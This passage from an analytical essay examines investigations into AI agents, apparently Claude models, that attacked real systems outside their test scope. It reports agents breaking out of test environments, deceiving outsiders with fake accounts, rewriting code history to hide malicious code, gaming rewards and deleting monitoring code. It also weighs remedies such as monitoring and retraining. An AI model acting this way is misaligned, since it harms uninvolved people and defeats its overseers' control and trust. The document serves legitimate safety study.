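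Reminders about scope lost much of their effect within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the latest message said that only the systems named in its task were in scope, but only 40% of the time when that message came three turns earlier. Anthropic had suggested in July that Claude would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompt had clearly set out the scope. The reminder result makes this less certain, because an instruction at the start of such a run would be hundreds of turns old by the time it mattered. But the model had already begun its attack when it received the reminder, and it might have followed a rule more reliably if it had read it before making any plan.

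These restarted runs all included the earlier transcript, which is a weakness because the model may have continued a pattern it would not have started.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with two experimental tools. One produces written descriptions of it, and the other measures how closely it resembles the activity that usually comes before a given word. Of 234 actions in which the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the descriptions for 44 (19%) suggested the environment was real. Activity linked to words such as "perhaps" was slightly more common in such passages than in comparable text (11.6% versus 8.2%).

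Anthropic considers these readings only weakly suggestive. The first tool can produce false descriptions, and some of its most striking output has an ordinary explanation. For example, it described one passage as building a justification for continuing, but the model was writing a justification at the time, so the tool may only have been describing the text. The readings are compatible with hidden doubt, but they don't establish that Mythos 5 knew the truth and denied it.

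### Different errors under a similar fault

The research model gave much more attention to whether its environment was real. Its target machine had shut down automatically after 24 hours, and the model reached the internet while looking for it. It then used roughly 50,000 tokens to test whether this internet was real. It wrongly concluded that it was inside a complete replica of the internet, and later mistook a neighbouring company's machines for targets set up for other contestants.

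This reasoning was biased too, though less so. Separate copies judged 66% of the evidence from that period to be signs of a real system, compared with 31% in the original reasoning. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model reached the wrong conclusion 75% of the time. It readily admitted this bias when questioned, unlike Mythos 5.

The model's decision to stop had been the most reassuring fact in the July account, but it was probably luck. When Anthropic repeatedly restarted the model from the moment it recognised the real company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every stretch of ten actions, it would more likely than not have stopped within about 130 actions, but if its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never have stopped. The cautious hope in the July account that more advanced models respond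 better had relied heavily on this one run.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for the company to take part. In 75% of samples it said it had permission, but it always withdrew the claim when Anthropic asked who had given permission.

| Model | What it got wrong | What made little difference | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
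| Mythos 5 | Whether the internet was real | Realistic evidence | A flat statement that the system was real, at least for its original plan |
| Research model | Whether the internet was real, and whose machines it had found | Recognising a real company's name (5.5% backed off) | A sentence inserted into its reasoning saying that the target was real |
| Opus 4.7 | Whether it had permission | A record showing a long-established business | A note prohibiting access |

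When a banner on the company's system said that access was not permitted, Opus 4.7 engaged the site in 23% of attempts, down from 69%, and most of those attempts involved only reading. Better evidence that the system was real would therefore not have helped Opus 4.7, while questions about permission immediately exposed its error. All three models had an open connection and a prompt saying they had none. This shared fault gave them the same opportunity but doesn't explain why their reasoning failed in different places.

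### Rebuilding the incidents

A few runs can't show how often a model behaves this way, so Anthropic built new exercises in which the only solution was outside the stated scope, on a simulated internet. Another AI model simulated the environment. Anthropic counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system.

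Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so much less often, in 31% and 33% of runs, but still more often than the earlier Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%). These figures fit better with Mythos 5 being unusually bad than with steady improvement across Claude models.

A second set of tests used ordinary programming jobs that a model could not finish without breaking out of its test environment. Mythos 5 tried to break out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic's chart shows a higher rate for Sonnet 4.6, at 70%, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the worst performer here too. The willingness to cross boundaries therefore extends beyond hacking exercises and beyond one model.

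The hacking results have a serious confound. In every run with a severely harmful action, the model had first written that something was fake. Mythos 5 called the whole environment simulated in 76% of these runs, and in the rest it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. The tests were in fact simulations, so a model that correctly recognized this and a model biased toward conclusions that would excuse the action would have written much the same thing.

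One comparison partly avoids this problem. When they concluded that they were in a simulation, the newer models were less likely than older ones to do severe harm, which is harder to explain by how well Anthropic disguised the test. The newer models also reached that conclusion less often, but this may only mean that they were worse at spotting a simulation.

### Looking for a cause in training

Anthropic searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild versions appeared in roughly 2–4% of training episodes, depending on the model and the stage. In these episodes, a model recognised a rule and then argued its way around it, most often on the grounds that the tests wouldn't check. The rate did not rise during training, although we would expect it to rise if the rewards had been reinforcing this reasoning.

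The closest match to the incident came from tasks on mock websites, some of which had no working solution. Models guessed passwords or made up data and wrote that this was acceptable because nothing was real. In one episode, Mythos 5 paid for a ticket with a colleague's card for the same reason. Such reasoning appeared in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes. Anthropic suspects that models trained mostly in simulations learn to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

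This is plausible, but the numbers don't clearly support it. In the relevant tasks, Mythos 5 used the excuse less as training went on, ending at 0.14%. Opus 5 ended at a higher rate, 0.21%, but behaved much better in the rebuilt incidents.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and gave one of them deliberately impossible tasks, where the only rewarded behaviour was accepting failure. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released it, which it now considers a mistake. The clearest result comes from a later experiment, in which Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more of these tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased, the copy averaged 2.8 and the released model 4.1.

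Because both models came from the same starting point, this is good evidence that such training reduces biased reasoning, but it doesn't show where the bias came from. Several older models, including Opus 4, scored worse than Mythos 5 on the same scale but had no known incident of this kind. Bias may do little damage until a model also has the skill and persistence to keep an attack going for more than a thousand actions.

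Anthropic also suspects reward hacking. It trained a model on 80 real training environments where it knew models could cheat, and that model would attack simulated outside systems to get a high score. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, a model trained this way carried it out in 38% of runs. None of the released models did, including Mythos 5. The experiment shows that reward hacking can produce attacks like these, but Mythos 5's result doesn't support the idea that it had the same problem to the same degree.

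### What the investigation did not find

Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. How much weight each finding deserves depends on how easily signs of such a goal, coordination or evasion could have appeared.

The evidence about goals is the strongest. When Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending a broken task without penalty, it always used the command within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during its incident, but a fault in the scaffold kept it running. A model with a general drive for access would have had less reason to stop. But neither result is evidence about Mythos 5.

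The absence of coordination is weak evidence because each run involved only one agent. The absence of concealment is also weak evidence, because a model that expects credit for breaking into a system has no reason to hide the break-in from the people who set the exercise. Mythos 5 was franker in its "private" notes, which suggests that it did not always tell those people everything.

### A second incident with the internet open on purpose

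UK AISI's July incident is a useful test of both accounts because the institute had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in 1 of 35 runs. Chance alone is unlikely to produce that gap, but the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

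Anthropic's July explanation can't account for this case, because the test was meant to include internet access, yet Mythos 5 gave the same excuse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation and found that the model often decided that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. The model could therefore form this belief without the false statement in Anthropic's prompt, which considerably supports the September account.

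The setup still contributed. According to AISI, a faulty prompt led the agent in some runs to think the task had no solution within its scope, and it had no instruction to leave real people alone. But it also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

Järviniemi and colleagues report that Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it stated that the attack would harm real people. This is more troubling than biased reasoning, because a misreading of the evidence can't account for it. The finding fits recklessness well, but it doesn't prove that the model knowingly chose to do harm, since the model may not have considered the question until asked. They also found similar but less prominent results in models from other developers, so nothing peculiar to Mythos 5's training can be the whole explanation.

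The UK case also limits two of Anthropic's reassuring findings. The Record reports that when a GitHub user exposed the malicious code, the agent rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence, claimed it had included the code by accident, and timed endorsements from fake accounts to look independent. Another agent offered to work with others on the same challenge. Mythos 5 can therefore conceal its actions and try to cooperate with others when this helps with its task. However, it aimed the known deception at outsiders who stood in its way, and AISI believes the agent did all of this to solve the challenge.

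This deception doesn't show whether the agent believed the software maintainer was a person or a character in a game, because fooling the maintainer would help it win either way.

The two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagree about why newer models behaved better. One explanation is that the newer models were trained better, and the other is that they realised they were being tested. The blackmail and shutdown tests suggest that a model can behave better or worse when it suspects a test. To distinguish the explanations, researchers would need to vary independently whether the model thinks the victims are fake and whether it thinks somebody is judging its conduct.

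### Later reports and outside checks

In September, Anthropic thought such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to attack anything. The company then published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), a report on actions Claude had taken on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, so the report doesn't contradict its view that the four intrusions were the worst cases. But the report shows that Claude also pushed past barriers during Anthropic's everyday use of its own models, which a false belief about one simulated network can't explain.

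Nearly all the evidence about the four intrusions comes from Anthropic, which built the models. METR agreed to investigate them independently for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff, but does not appear to have published its findings. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a separate and much more limited piece of work. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. The UK institute's experiments are the best outside check so far, but they concern a different incident.

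### Between a mistake and misalignment

Biased reasoning doesn't fit easily into either category. Google DeepMind counts harm as misalignment only if the system knowingly caused it against the developer's intent, so under this definition, Mythos 5 made a mistake if it sincerely believed that nothing was real. But a model that was merely bad at judging evidence would also sometimes take a simulated system for a real one and stop unnecessarily, whereas Mythos 5's errors mostly allowed it to continue.

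Copies of Mythos 5 with no task to finish read the evidence much more accurately than the copy that had one. Similarly, the volunteers in the motorcycle lawsuit experiment read the file more fairly before they had a side.

The label matters less than what it predicts. Better information should correct a mistaken model but have little effect on one that knowingly disregards what people want. Mythos 5 ignored better information until it became impossible to explain away. If that is a general tendency, we would expect the model to interpret other unclear rules and warnings in whatever way lets it finish its task. Opus 4.7's assumption that it had permission looks like a version of the same tendency.

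Anthropic admits that its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The finding of recklessness largely doesn't depend on that question. Mythos 5 went ahead despite estimating a 5% chance that it would be attacking real strangers, and taking that risk would have been wrong even if the estimate was sincere.

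## Choosing what to change while the cause is uncertain

Anthropic changed how it tests models before it had determined why Claude attacked real systems. By the end of August, it had temporarily paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and moved its riskiest internal tests into stronger isolation. It had also built a monitor that blocks an escape attempt before the command runs, ends the task and alerts a person. These changes make sense whether the models were confused, biased or reckless. Other remedies, such as retraining a model, are worthwhile only if a particular explanation is true.

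### Remedies for many causes and for one

To sort remedies, investigators can take each explanation that is still plausible and ask how much each remedy would help if it were true. This table does so for three broad kinds of explanation:

| Remedy | Misunderstanding | Persistence or reward hacking | Scheming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation and limited permissions | Helps | Helps unless the model finds a gap | Helps unless the model finds a gap |
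| Live monitoring that can stop a run | Helps | Helps | Helps less, because the model may avoid the monitor |
| Clearer instructions | Helps most | Helps partly | May help only while the model expects checks |
| Retraining | Helps little if the materials were at fault | Helps if it reaches the habit | May teach the model to hide |
| Delayed release | Mostly wasted | Helps if developers use the time to retrain | Helps if developers use the time to find the hidden goal |

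Isolation and limited permissions are the most dependable changes because they work regardless of why the model acts. Clearer instructions are less dependable but take little effort. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If somebody leaves the connection open by mistake, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to think nothing it sees is real. Partners should also check that each task has a solution, and let the model try to break out under close supervision before the real tests begin.

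Changes to training depend more on identifying the right cause. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and was gaming a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. In April the company froze changes to its main training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks. A month of repairs is worthwhile if flawed tasks teach models to misbehave, but it would not have closed the internet connection that the test builders left open.

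Whether an incident should change our expectations of future models depends even more on its cause. An incident caused by a mislabelled file is no reason to expect worse from the next model, but if the cause was a tendency that grows with training, the next model may need stronger safeguards before anyone tests it.

Companies also have options between doing nothing and withdrawing a model. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* suggests accepting a less useful model in return for closer monitoring, or giving the safety team more staff and computing power. A larger safety team would help under most explanations, so a company can reasonably expand its team before it knows which explanation is right.

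### When retraining is worth its cost

In an invented example, a company's agent has broken out of a test environment. The cause is either the setup alone or the setup together with a harmful tendency in the model, which only retraining would remove. On a single scale of loss, fixing the setup counts as 1, and fixing it and retraining the model counts as 10. Leaving the tendency untreated, if the model has it, eventually causes harm that counts as 200.

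If *p* is the probability that the model has the tendency, the expected costs are:

Fix the setup only: 1 + 200*p*

Fix the setup and retrain: 10

Retraining costs an extra 9 and avoids an expected loss of 200*p*, so it is worthwhile when *p* is greater than 9/200, or 4.5%. The company should therefore retrain even if it thinks the tendency is probably absent, unless it can get the probability below 4.5%.

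Investigators may then be able to leave some disagreements unsettled. In the earlier example of an agent that switched off a logging tool, the probability of evasion was 55% or 19%, depending on how much two pieces of evidence overlapped. With these costs, both probabilities are high enough to justify retraining. But somebody who began with much more sceptical odds reached 2%, which is too low, so the disagreement about starting odds would still matter.

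The threshold also depends on the estimate of harm, which is usually the least certain number. If the harm from leaving the tendency untreated is 50, the threshold rises to 18%, and if it is 2,000, the threshold falls to 0.45%. Two people can agree about the evidence and still want different remedies because they disagree about the harm. Stating the probability and the harm separately helps, since the logs provide evidence about the probability but may contain very little about the harm.

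### When retraining hides the problem

The 4.5% threshold assumes that retraining always works. Training that penalises visible misbehaviour can instead teach a model to misbehave where nobody is looking. Anthropic tries not to train on a model's chain of thought for this reason, but found that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its runs. When Anthropic added a monitor to its training environments, it modified the monitor so that training would not reward the model for evading it.

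If retraining removes the tendency with probability *q* and otherwise leaves it as harmful as before, the threshold becomes 9/(200*q*). A hidden tendency may do more damage than a visible one, because people stop looking for it. In the last column of this table, the harm from a hidden tendency is therefore set at 300 instead of 200.

| Chance that retraining works | Threshold if a hidden tendency costs 200 | Threshold if it costs 300 |
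|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 75% | 6% | 7.2% |
| 50% | 9% | 18% |
| 25% | 18% | Never worth it |

In the bottom right cell, retraining does harm on average if the model has the tendency and wastes money if it doesn't. The company would do better to keep the model isolated, or not use it, while looking for a better treatment.

To estimate *q*, the company could test the retrained model in situations unlike those used in retraining. It could also reserve one monitor that never influences training. If the misbehaviour disappears in the retraining situations but persists in the new ones, the retraining has probably taught the model what to avoid showing.

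### When to keep investigating

Further investigation is valuable only if its result could change the decision. Suppose retraining works, the company thinks there is a 10% chance the model has the tendency, and a test would catch 80% of models that have it and wrongly flag 10% of those that don't. Without the test, the company should retrain, at a cost of 10 units. The test has a 17% chance of flagging the model, in which case the company retrains. If the model isn't flagged, the probability that it has the tendency falls to 2.4%, and the company only fixes the setup. Testing therefore lowers the expected cost to about 6.5 units, so the test is worth up to 3.5 units.

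The same test can't change the decision if the starting probability is 30%, because a clean result lowers it only to 8.7% and the company should still retrain. It also can't change the decision at 0.5%, because a flag raises the probability only to 3.9%, which is too low to justify retraining. An investigator who wants more time should therefore be able to name a possible result that would change the decision.

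Harm can also build up during the wait. If the harm of 200 builds up evenly over a year, each week of delay in the 10% case adds about 0.3 units of expected harm, which is the weekly harm multiplied by the 8% chance that the tendency exists and the test will catch it. The test's advantage disappears after about 11 weeks, or sooner if the test is expensive. Tighter isolation reduces the harm the agent can do each week, so fixing the setup first gives investigators more time.

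The company should also save a copy of the original model before retraining it. Outside investigators could not rerun the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and a company that overwrites its own model similarly loses the ability to rerun it.

### A ladder of lessons

The decision to retrain concerns one model, but people often want to draw wider lessons from an incident, about other tasks, a way of training, or AI as a whole. A wider lesson covers more unobserved cases, so it needs more evidence. The table shows this for the agent that deleted its monitoring code.

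| Scope of the lesson | Possible claim | Extra evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| This model in this setting | It deletes a slow monitor when asked for a faster program | Many reruns, with a fast monitor as a comparison |
| This model elsewhere | It disables checks that obstruct its task | New tasks and tools that played no part in forming the explanation |
| This training method | Rewarding speed in this way produces such models | Copies of one model, trained with and without the suspected rewards |
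| AI systems in general | Capable agents tend to disable oversight | The same result across developers and training methods, and a reason to expect it in future models |

Reruns should also establish how common the behaviour is. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* recommends looking for the conditions that make the behaviour most harmful, which is easier than finding every condition that produces it. A company may learn more from finding that the agent also deletes backups than from measuring exactly how often it deletes the monitor.

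Anthropic deliberately trained a model on tasks that allowed cheating. Afterwards, the model attacked simulated systems, tampered with its own reward, and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Before the training, it had not misbehaved to the same degree in the simulated attacks. The comparison is good evidence that this kind of training can cause serious misbehaviour well beyond ordinary cheating. The claim that weaker versions of the same fault caused the Claude incidents is separate, and Anthropic calls it a hypothesis.

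Claims about AI systems in general are the hardest to support. Even if models from three companies all disable a monitor, the cause could still be a type of training task that all three companies use. To rule that out, researchers would need to test models trained in quite different ways.

A company does not have to prove a lesson before acting on it, since here too it can weigh the consequences of acting against those of not acting. A 20% chance that a set of training tasks is teaching bad habits may justify suspending those tasks for a month, but it doesn't justify publicly claiming that the training method produces dangerous models.

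### Learning from very few events

Serious incidents are rare, so investigators often have to learn from one. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two strategies organisations use to do this. One is to experience the event more richly, by studying many aspects of it and interpreting it in several ways. The other is to simulate experience, by examining events that nearly happened and working out how history might have gone differently.

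March and colleagues judge these strategies by reliability (roughly, whether people come to share an interpretation) and validity (whether the interpretation is correct). The strategies guarantee neither, and an organisation can achieve one without the other. If a company's staff all repeat the same account of an incident, for example, the lesson is reliable, but the account may still be wrong.

Investigators of an AI incident can rerun it, which most of the organisations in earlier research on accidents could not do. They can restart the model from the minute before it broke a rule and watch what it does a thousand times. All of those runs come from one model in a single incident, so they can be enough to settle a lesson about that model in that setting, but they add almost no evidence for a lesson about AI in general.

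Ordinary work is another source of evidence. Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) argues that organisations can learn without accidents, and that those which ignore everyday work may miss slow changes until something goes wrong. An AI company could read a random sample of routine transcripts, count how often agents work around small obstacles, and use the count as a baseline for any incident. If agents met impossible tasks in 30% of harmless runs, for example, an impossible task alone would be a poor explanation for a break-in.

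Aviation also learns from near accidents. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which American pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential reports. Pilots who report their own possible violations receive limited protection from penalties. Analysts noticed in these reports that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even when they followed at the prescribed distance. But the finding did not reach the right officials, and nobody acted until this turbulence had caused several accidents.

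A shared system for AI incidents would face some of the same choices as the airlines' reporting system. Pooling reports from the whole country lets analysts see patterns that one airline might dismiss as isolated events. The airline system removes companies' names so that competitors will report, but analysts then can't trace a problem to the airline that needs to fix it. Tamuz also warns that changes in the number of voluntary reports don't reliably show changes in safety. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that NASA's near-miss records improved when leaders emphasised safety and the importance of a project. A rise in reported AI incidents could similarly mean that staff have become more willing to report them.

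### Why near misses make people feel safe

An agent that escapes its test environment without doing damage gives its developers a warning. People tend not to learn from such warnings. Dillon and Tinsley found that participants rated a manager saved by luck about as highly as a successful one. In a second set of studies, they found that people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than those who did not.

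The near miss made people feel safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley suggest that people form the feeling by association and the estimate by applying rules. If so, an AI company can't rely on a risk figure in a report to keep its staff cautious after a near miss.

The way people interpret a near miss can reverse its effect on how much risk they take next. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks, while people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held across different levels of expertise.

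This difference also appears outside experiments. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley found in *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (2016) that airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines, but after near misses only when there were obvious signs of serious danger. Madsen told The Daily Universe that near misses that seem benign "might be slipping through the cracks" (*BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016).

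A report on a near miss should explain what prevented harm and whether the same thing would prevent it next time. "The agent obtained a password for the live database, but the password had expired the day before" gives readers a better sense of the danger than "no customer data was affected". Vivid wording can also exaggerate the danger. AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses* warns that safety professionals tend to treat a run of near misses as a sign that an accident is overdue, a version of the gambler's fallacy. The opposite mistake is to assume that the luck will continue.

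### False alarms and missed warnings

With the costs in the invented example, a company that retrains whenever the probability of a harmful tendency is just above 4.5% will find about 95% of the time that the model had none. Retraining is still the right decision, because one missed warning costs as much as about 22 unnecessary retrainings. People who judge decisions by their results will see a long series of false alarms, so the company can protect itself by recording the probability and the costs before it acts.

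False alarms also use up attention. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?* notes that investigating a model's motives takes so much labour that a flood of false alarms would make it impossible. Something similar may have happened in training at Anthropic, where automatic monitors flagged faulty environments faster than people could deal with them. Reviewers also sometimes wrongly dismissed the flags as false alarms, so some flawed environments stayed in use longer.

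There is less evidence that one false alarm destroys public trust. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of South Carolina residents in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed their state and struck North Carolina. Hurricane Fran threatened them later that year. The study found no sign that people ignored the warning about Fran because the one about Bertha had been a false alarm. However, everyone could see that Bertha was a real storm. Outsiders can't check a claim about a model's motives as easily, and they may conclude that somebody invented it to attract attention.

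Much of the damage to a company's credibility comes from what it claims about an incident rather than from the precautions it takes. A company can retrain a model because there is a 10% chance of a harmful tendency, and say publicly that the tendency is probably absent. If later tests find nothing, it has not misled anyone. If it instead announces on the same evidence that the model is scheming, it will probably have to retract the claim. If it says the model was merely confused, it will usually be right, but if it is wrong, people may be less careful with a model that is still in use.

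### Publishing a provisional explanation

Companies often have to explain an incident before they understand it. A useful early account gives a separate level of confidence for each of its claims, because the order of events may be nearly certain while the motive is little more than a guess. The company in the example of the deleted monitoring code might publish something like this, with invented figures:

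| Part of the account | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| What happened | The agent deleted the monitoring code. Logs that it could not edit confirm this (99%). |
| Why it was possible | The agent had write access, and nobody had to approve the deletion (95%). |
| Why the agent did it | To speed up the program (70%), by mistake (15%), to avoid monitoring (5%), or for some other reason (10%). |
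| What would overturn this | Reruns in which the agent deletes a fast monitor about as often as a slow one. |
| What has changed already | The monitoring code is now read-only, and deletions need approval. |
| Next update | In four weeks, or sooner if reruns contradict the explanation. |

Given the costs above, the 5% chance that the agent wanted to avoid monitoring is just enough to justify retraining, even though the company thinks an innocent explanation is much more likely. If retraining has only a 75% chance of working, a 5% chance is no longer enough to justify it. Publishing the figures lets outsiders see which assumption the decision depends on.

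Stated confidence is often too high. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found their intuitions "overwhelmingly overconfident". Companies that explain incidents could check whether they have the same problem by recording how confident they are in each explanation and whether it holds up against later evidence. If they are well calibrated, about nine in ten of the explanations they rate at 90% should hold up.

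Anthropic's August account is worth copying in part. It listed the unanswered questions and the methods Anthropic was using to answer them. But Anthropic gave no probabilities and did not state which results would change its mind, so readers could not tell in advance how much its September findings should shift the explanation.
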